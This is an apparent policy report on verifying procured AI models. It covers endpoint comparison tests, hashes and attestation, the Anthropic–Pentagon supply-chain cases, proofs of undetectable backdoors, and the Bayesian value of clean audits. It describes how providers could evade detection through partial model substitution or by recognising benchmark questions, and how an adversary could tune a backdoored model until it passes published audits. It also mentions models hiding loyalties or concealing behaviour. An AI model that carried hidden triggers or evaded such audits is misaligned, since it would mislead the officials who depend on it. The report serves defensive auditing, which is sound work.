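The supplier can replace the weights behind an API without changing the product's name or telling anyone. It can also compress the weights to save memory, a step called quantization. The version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, for example, stored each weight in eight bits instead of sixteen. Routing software can send some requests to a cheaper model and others to the one the ministry approved.

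The text supplied with a question can also change while the model's weights stay the same. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. A revised system prompt, or a change in the documents that a search tool adds to the model's input, could plausibly affect a briefing as much.

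CAISI measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their suppliers' outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The public versions run with these safeguards on, so an agency that bought one would get a different configuration from the one CAISI tested. CAISI warned of a similar difference with hosted versions of the Chinese models.

Finally, an integrator, a company that builds the model into a larger product, may fine-tune it or choose the wrong edition. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how, in 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial edition of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic makes another edition, Claude Gov, for national security users. The commercial edition has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, while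 Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores and can't affect the answers. Test results for one edition would therefore be a poor predictor of when the other refuses.

| What changes | What the agency can see with API access | What it can see with weights access |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | An announcement, or a noticeable change in the answers | A different file |
| Compression | Usually very little | A different file |
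| System prompt | Its own prompt, but not one the supplier adds | The whole prompt, if the agency runs the software |
| Filters | Refusals, but not always what caused them | The filters, if the agency runs them |
| Routing to another model | Only signs in the answers | Every model it has installed |
| Retrieved documents | The sources, if the system lists them | The full input, if the agency runs the search |
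| Fine-tuning by an integrator | Only signs in the answers | A different or additional file, if the integrator hands it over |

With training access, an agency can also read the supplier's records, which may explain why a new version was made and what data went into it, but the records don't show which version a server is running today.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

An agency with API access can still compare the API's answers with those from a copy of the model it trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The agency would send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to the trusted copy. Individual answers will differ even if the models are identical, so the test compares the two sets as a whole.

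One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result will be close to zero. To find out how large a result chance could produce, a program pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates, repeating this thousands of times. If the real result is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the test reports a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

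*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to eight model configurations from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions. A second method, which identifies a model by its characteristic responses, gave broadly similar results.

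The reference in that study was the official service, so the method works for closed models, whose weights only the company holds. But it can't show whether the official service has changed. To detect such a change, the ministry could save several thousand answers on the day it approves the model and compare later answers with them. This wouldn't show whether the endpoint was running the advertised model when the ministry approved it.

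### What the comparison misses

How often such a test succeeds depends on the size of the change. Compression is hard to detect from scores alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models scored nearly the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. If compression lowered a model's score from 80% to 79%, the ministry would need about 26,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the same kind of calculation as for the paired briefings. Detecting a fall to 75% would take only about 1,100 from each. A small drop may also have an innocent explanation, such as a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the computer picks tokens.

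A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If it does so at random for a share s of requests, the difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion:

MMD² = s² × (MMD² if every request went to the cheaper model)

If the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, MMD² is a hundredth of what it would be if every request went there, and the ministry would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution. The provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

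*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to withstand these tactics. For each prompt, the test scores the endpoint's answer and ranks that score among the scores of the reference model's answers. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that bunch together over many prompts indicate a difference. The researchers tried the test on compressed, jailbroken, fine-tuned and completely replaced models, and compared it with two established tests on three public APIs.

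Better statistics can't detect a change that affects none of the test prompts. If a change affects a share f of all prompts, the chance that a test of n random prompts includes at least one affected prompt is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 1,000 test prompts include one | Chance that 30,000 include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
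| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 26% |

The real detection rate would be lower still, because one odd answer among a thousand barely moves the average. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, since the result covers only the samples tested. The crisis staff would therefore probably miss a change affecting only briefings on one border if they ran a general comparison. They could instead write all the test prompts about that border. They should send these prompts from the accounts that officers normally use, because a provider can treat one customer differently from another.

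If each weekly test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the ministry would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Differences in processors or software can also alter answers slightly when the weights are the same. The ministry would need someone to investigate each alarm and a stricter threshold for routine checks, which would make small changes even harder to catch.

### Checking the files and the machine

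If the ministry has the weights, it can avoid most of this guesswork. It computes a hash of the file it tested, and its software computes the hash again whenever it loads the model. The hashes would differ even if the file had been replaced with a compressed or slightly retrained copy that the ministry couldn't detect with any practical number of questions.

The check has to cover everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt, the settings, the filters and the program that runs the model. For example, an integrator could change the model's answers by adding a small separate file of LoRA weights, and the hash of the main weights would still match.

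A digital signature shows only that someone with the supplier's secret key signed the file, so a thief who takes the key can sign anything. A new version from the supplier would also carry a valid signature, even though the ministry had never tested it. The ministry should therefore accept only a file whose hash matches the one it approved.

An isolated network prevents the supplier from reaching the model over the internet, but a technician could still bring in a new file on a drive, so the hash check remains necessary.

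Hardware attestation can extend these checks to a machine that someone else runs:

1. The ministry sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
2. A protected part of the processor measures the software that has been loaded, usually by hashing it.
3. It signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The ministry checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value.

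If the measurement covers the weights and the approved software handles every request, a ministry with only API access could confirm which model is answering. But it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the measured program. It would also need to know the hash of the model it tested, either by getting it from the supplier or by running the tests on the same attested system.

These methods can prove that the approved files are running in the approved environment, but not that the files are benign. A model with a backdoor planted before approval would still pass these checks.

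### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two US courts considered what a supplier can change after delivery. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a separate court.

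The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic denied that it can see or control deployed models and supported the denial with declarations from two executives. They said that the company only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor, and that Claude can't receive a small update as ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The testers use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier results and human responses.

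The government did not dispute this account, and it changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation, but in his next one, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

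On 27 August that court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found the label unlawful. Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic undisputedly had no backdoor access to deployed models. She added that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced. The lack of evidence was a reasonable basis for deciding a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish that the tests would find such a vulnerability, especially a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

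Judge Lin also observed that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. This helped Anthropic in court because it meant the risk was not unique to Claude. It also gives agencies a reason to retest every supplier's updates.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, but said a concern remained because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

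On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The law in this case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The court answered the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training. It said the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

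The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other, narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, says both rulings could face years of appeals.

Neither court decided whether a hidden change in a new Claude model would be found. The evidence that Anthropic can't reach deployed models came from its own executives. A ministry that runs the model itself could check much of that claim by blocking outside connections and comparing hashes. In the American case, a contractor or cloud provider may run the model, and the finding about Anthropic's access doesn't show what those companies could change.

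### The cost of freezing a model

The court's remark about amber points to a real drawback of frozen weights. If the ministry keeps one version, the supplier can't change it, and the test results still describe the model in use. But the model also keeps its faults, and when attackers invent a new way to hijack models, it remains exposed until someone protects or replaces it. It also has no information about events after its training, such as a change of government across the border, unless the staff supply documents about them.

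A repair to a model like Claude arrives as a whole new model, so it could fix one fault and introduce another. If testing the new model takes six weeks, the ministry has to choose between using the old one with a known fault for that long and switching immediately to one it hasn't tested. The choice should depend on the fault. If the old model sometimes misnumbers a citation, analysts can check the citations while testing continues. If a hidden instruction in a report can make it leave out a brigade, the staff should stop using it for briefings on the day's reports, or at least have analysts read the original reports as well.

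During the tests, the staff can give both versions the same daily reports and compare the resulting briefings. They should also keep the old version in reserve after the switch.

### When to test again

A regular schedule would catch some changes late, so the ministry's contract should require notice of the following before they take effect, where the supplier or integrator controls them. Each should cause at least a partial retest:

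- **New or altered weights**, including compression and fine-tuning. The staff should repeat the full acceptance test and any inspection of the weights.
- **A new host, processor type, serving program or routing rule.** A comparison with saved answers can come first, followed by the full test if it finds a difference.
- **A changed system prompt, filter or setting.** The staff should rerun the cases it could affect, including the name swaps.
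- **A new search tool or source of documents.** They should repeat the hijacking tests and check which reports the briefing leaves out.
- **A new use**, such as another border, language or type of decision. The old test cases may not cover it.
- **A failed hash, attestation or comparison test, or news that someone has tampered with the supplier's data.** The staff should stop relying on the model for important decisions until they know the cause.

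## How much a clean audit should raise confidence

Suppose the ministry's specialists test the model, search it for triggers, inspect the weights and read whatever records they can get, and find no sign of tampering. How much this should reassure the minister depends on how often the same checks would catch a tampered model. Mathematicians have proved that, for some backdoors, no practical check can do better than chance.

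### Backdoors that no audit can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is about customers who pay an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In one example, a bank wants a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The one it receives does well on the bank's own test cases, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that will get it approved.

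They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. For any auditing program that flags suspicious models, this means

P(flag | backdoored model) − P(flag | sound model) ≈ 0

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An auditor with unlimited time, which no real auditor has, might still succeed.

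How widely the proof applies depends on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only send queries, a dishonest company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the auditor won't find even one input that the original and backdoored versions treat differently. This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also relies on.

The result for an auditor with full access is more striking but covers far fewer models. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the auditor can't tell the two versions apart. The proof assumes that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that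 the weights must come from a known random distribution, and the weights of an already trained model do not.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for deeper networks of a restricted type, where even unlimited computing power would barely help the auditor. They also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended undetectability to language models, even when the auditor has full access, though Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as "far from practical".

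This means that no supplier or auditor can truthfully promise a method that finds every backdoor in every kind of model. It is not evidence that a model on sale today contains the kind of backdoor described above.

### When defence is possible

Other results favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add poisoned examples, each pairing an input with the answer the attacker wants. If a model can learn from those examples what counts as a trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

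An outsider who plants poisoned web pages therefore probably can't hide a trigger as thoroughly as the 2022 proofs allow. A supplier controls much more of the training, so Kaneko's result doesn't restrict the supplier in the same way. The result also assumes the defender already has inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko suggests getting them from red-teaming or analysis of past incidents, but a ministry auditing a new model would usually have none.

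In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defender could at least recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game in which the attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender then gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

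With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if

ε × (VC dimension) is much smaller than 1

where ε is the largest share of inputs on which the attacker may change the answer, and the VC dimension measures how many different patterns functions of that type can fit. A defender with realistic computing power can still win if functions of that type are easy to learn from examples. But for functions as complex as general computer circuits, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists, under certain cryptographic assumptions. Large neural networks can represent very complex circuits, so the favourable results probably don't help the ministry much. The defender's chances also depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, as the ministry's adversary would, the defender could not win the game.

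A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. For the classifiers in the 2022 study, adding random noise to each input can work if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little more training is less reliable, because some of the backdoors survive it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender with only query access can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor. This works only if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and no such structure is known for the question of whether a neighbouring state will attack.

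### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists about guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system will accept. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. It bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved, and it treats guardrails as a set of such rules. Officials could easily mistake this proof for a separate result about backdoors.

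The last step of the argument is open to question. The proof shows that the guardrails cannot verify a statement about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, not a statement about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would also resist every attack, but it would be useless. The conclusion does fit the results of CAISI's red-teaming competition, in which attackers hijacked all 13 models at least once.

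The proof concerns misuse by jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user, but the ministry is worried that someone may have tampered with the weights beforehand. A model can have a backdoor however good its guardrails are, so the proof has no bearing on whether an auditor would find a trigger. It is more relevant to hijacking, because confusing text in retrieved documents can also mislead a guardrail, as Vassilev notes. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Those preparations would also help against a backdoor.

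### What a clean result does to the odds

The proofs don't tell the ministry how likely it is that its own model is compromised. Bayes' rule shows how a clean audit should change that probability:

P(compromised | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the prior, the probability before the audit that the model is compromised. The detection rate d is the share of compromised models that the audit catches, and f is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these rates for models that governments buy.

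If 100 of 10,000 supplied models (1%) are compromised, an audit that catches 75% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would pass 25 compromised models and 9,405 sound ones. The probability that a model that passes is compromised is then 25 / 9,430, or about 0.27%. If the audit catches only 20% of compromised models, it passes 80 of them, and the probability is about 0.84%, only slightly below the original 1%.

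| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 75% | After a clean audit that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.84% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

In this table, the prior affects the final probability more than the audit does. Even the better audit cuts the probability only to about a quarter of its starting value. An official who starts at 10% because she distrusts the supplier will still be more worried after a clean result than a colleague who started at 1% was before the audit. The two can disagree about using the model even if they agree about every test. The ministry should therefore write down its prior and its reasons before the audit begins.

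The formula also shows what the 2022 theorem means in practice. If a backdoor is undetectable, an audit flags backdoored models no more often than sound ones, so d equals f. The two terms then cancel, and a clean result leaves the probability unchanged.

A flag from the better audit would raise the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 13%, because the audit flags 75 compromised models along with 495 sound ones. That is reason enough to investigate, but a ministry that rejected every flagged model would turn away between six and seven sound ones for each compromised one.

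Auditors can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a model, but they will then miss more compromised models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) set the threshold so that an AI auditor wrongly flagged 1% of cases. The auditor still caught some examples of every attack, but it did worst on subliminal learning, and even when it caught an example of that attack, it had often suspected a different one. A single detection rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of attack.

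### Two audits with the same blind spot

A second audit can add a great deal or almost nothing, depending on whether it misses the same compromised models as the first. Suppose each audit catches 75% of compromised models. If their misses are independent, only one compromised model in sixteen passes both. If they miss the same models, one in four passes both, the same as with a single audit.

| What the second audit catches among compromised models that the first missed | Probability of compromise after two clean results, from a prior of 1% |
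|---|---|
| 75% (independent misses) | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.25% |
| None | 0.28% |

In the last case, the second clean result provides no reassurance, even though the two audits might look quite different. The questioning techniques that Lamerton and Roger tried all missed the secret loyalty until the auditors knew the politician's name. Without the name, an automated auditing tool called Petri also gave the altered models about the same scores as the untouched ones. If the ministry had hired a different firm to apply each method, and none of the firms knew the name, it would have received several clean reports that all missed the loyalty.

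Two audits can also miss the same problem because both teams use the same AI model as an auditor, work from the same list of suspected triggers, or rely on the same documents from the supplier. When the ministry commissions a second audit, it should therefore choose a team that would fail for different reasons. For example, one team could examine the weights while another, without seeing the first team's list, writes test cases with people who know the border.

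### Why measured rates may not apply to a state

Measured detection rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, mostly for flaws the researchers planted themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that models that freely confess a hidden behaviour are a poor substitute for ones that conceal it, because auditors detect the confessing models trivially. Training the models not to confess makes the test harder, but it doesn't reproduce everything a foreign intelligence service might do.

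Such a service could run the published audit methods on its own tampered model and keep changing the model until it passed. Those methods would then miss the tampering, even if they had caught 90% of flaws in laboratory tests. The ministry therefore has good reason to keep some of its methods and test cases secret.

An average detection rate can also hide which kinds of compromised model an audit misses. Suppose that 80 of the 100 compromised models in the earlier example contain crude flaws and that a skilled state compromised the other 20. The audit catches 90% of the crude ones but only 5% of the state's, no better than its false-alarm rate. Overall it catches 73%, but 19 of the 27 it misses are the state's. The state therefore accounts for about 70% of the compromised models that pass, up from 20% before the audit.

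This calculation leaves out deterrence. Even a modest chance that an audit would discover a backdoor might deter some attacks by states, which would lower the prior. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a state caught attacking an American company faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. A state may also be reluctant to use a rare method of attack on a minor target. But deterrence depends on tracing the attack to its source, and an audit that finds a backdoor doesn't necessarily show who put it there.

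### What stronger audits would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit. The levels apply to a developer as well as its models, because an audit of one well-behaved model can miss a less secure system elsewhere in the company.

| Level and usual length | Access the auditors need | What they could still miss |
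|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, with its written reasoning, token probabilities and the option of switching filters off; some internal information and staff interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some internal access to the main systems; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; interviews across the company | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
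| AAL-3, high: several years | The weights of all models, the training data, detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, and authority to examine any process | Extremely sophisticated deception, collusion between several parties, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

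Neither an ordinary API contract nor a download of the model's weights would give the ministry enough access for even the lowest level of audit, AAL-1. That audit also needs the developer's written statements about training and interviews with key staff. Auditors at this level largely take those statements at face value. An AAL-1 audit is suited to finding mistakes and obvious gaps, but the ministry mainly fears deliberate concealment.

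Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 addresses shared blind spots by using several teams with "no shared dependencies". But in January 2026 the researchers judged it infeasible, and thought it might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

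Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain business if governments adopted the proposal. The ministry also can't put "AAL-2" into Bayes' rule, because the levels aren't detection rates. An AAL-2 report would give the ministry better evidence for choosing a prior, and some assurance that the tests took place as the company described them.

### The same probability in different uses

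Whether 0.27% is low enough depends on what the ministry does with the answers. Let p be the probability that the model is compromised, q the chance that a compromised model would change a decision before anyone noticed, and L the resulting loss. Using the model makes sense only if its benefit B is greater than the expected loss:

B > p × q × L

Suppose first that nobody checks the answers, so q is 1. For summaries of public news reports, the harm from bad advice might be a hundred times the benefit of the model's help. The ministry could accept any p below 1%, so 0.27% would be low enough. For advice on whether to escalate a conflict, the harm might be ten thousand times the benefit. The limit would then be 0.01%, and 0.27% would be 27 times too high. These ratios are also illustrations, and many people would put the harm of an unnecessary war higher.

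A 0.27% chance of compromise is also quite different from a 0.27% error rate, which is the kind of rate the 3/n bound limits. A 0.27% error rate means about three wrong answers in a thousand, scattered over the year and mostly on unimportant questions. With a 0.27% chance of compromise, the model is almost certainly sound, but if it isn't, an adversary may choose which answer will be wrong and would have little reason to use the backdoor on an unimportant one.

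Further audits would lower p, but the ministry can also lower q. In the escalation example, p × q has to fall below 0.01%. With p at 0.27%, q must be below about 4%, so officials would have to stop at least 96 in every 100 attempts to mislead them.

### Depending less on one model

The staff can have a second company's model summarise the same reports, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, and investigate where the two briefings differ.

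Comparing two models' answers would miss any fault that both models share, and shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A ministry that bought both might have gained little by checking one against the other.

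Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the answers of others. The markers gave too high a score to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. These were ordinary mistakes, and two models that share them need not share a backdoor unless their developers used the same poisoned text. Sound models also often disagree about what a state should do, so officers can't treat every difference as a warning sign. Someone has to decide which model is right, and that person may prefer the one that agrees with the minister.

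Requiring a report number for every factual claim works well against invented facts if an analyst opens enough of the reports. If a briefing makes forty claims and one is false, checking ten at random gives only a 25% chance of finding the false one.

Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing report has no citation to follow. The analyst can pick reports at random and ask whether the briefing should have mentioned them. If the briefing omits one vital report out of four hundred, reading twenty gives a 5% chance of finding it. The analyst could improve the odds by choosing reports on the most sensitive subjects, but would have to guess which subjects the attacker cares about. The analyst also can't trace a judgement such as "unlikely" to a report number. The ministry could ask the model to list the evidence for each such judgement, but a slanted model could give a selective list.

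The ministry can also rule that no order to mobilise, open fire or close the border may be based on a model's advice. This rule doesn't depend on finding the fault, so it would limit the harm even from a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable.

The rule is weak because it doesn't cover the judgements behind the barred decisions. If a model estimates that twelve enemy brigades are ready when only eight are, its estimate may lead to an order to mobilise. An analyst might copy the estimate into another paper, where the next reader wouldn't know that it came from a model. To be effective, the rule would have to cover the estimates behind each barred decision, and staff would have to mark any passage that a model wrote.

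Officials will also be most tempted to make exceptions when reports arrive faster than they can read them. The ministry should decide in advance who may lift the ban. It should also keep enough analysts in practice to work without the model, because officials may drop the ban as soon as a crisis begins if nobody has prepared a briefing by hand for two years.
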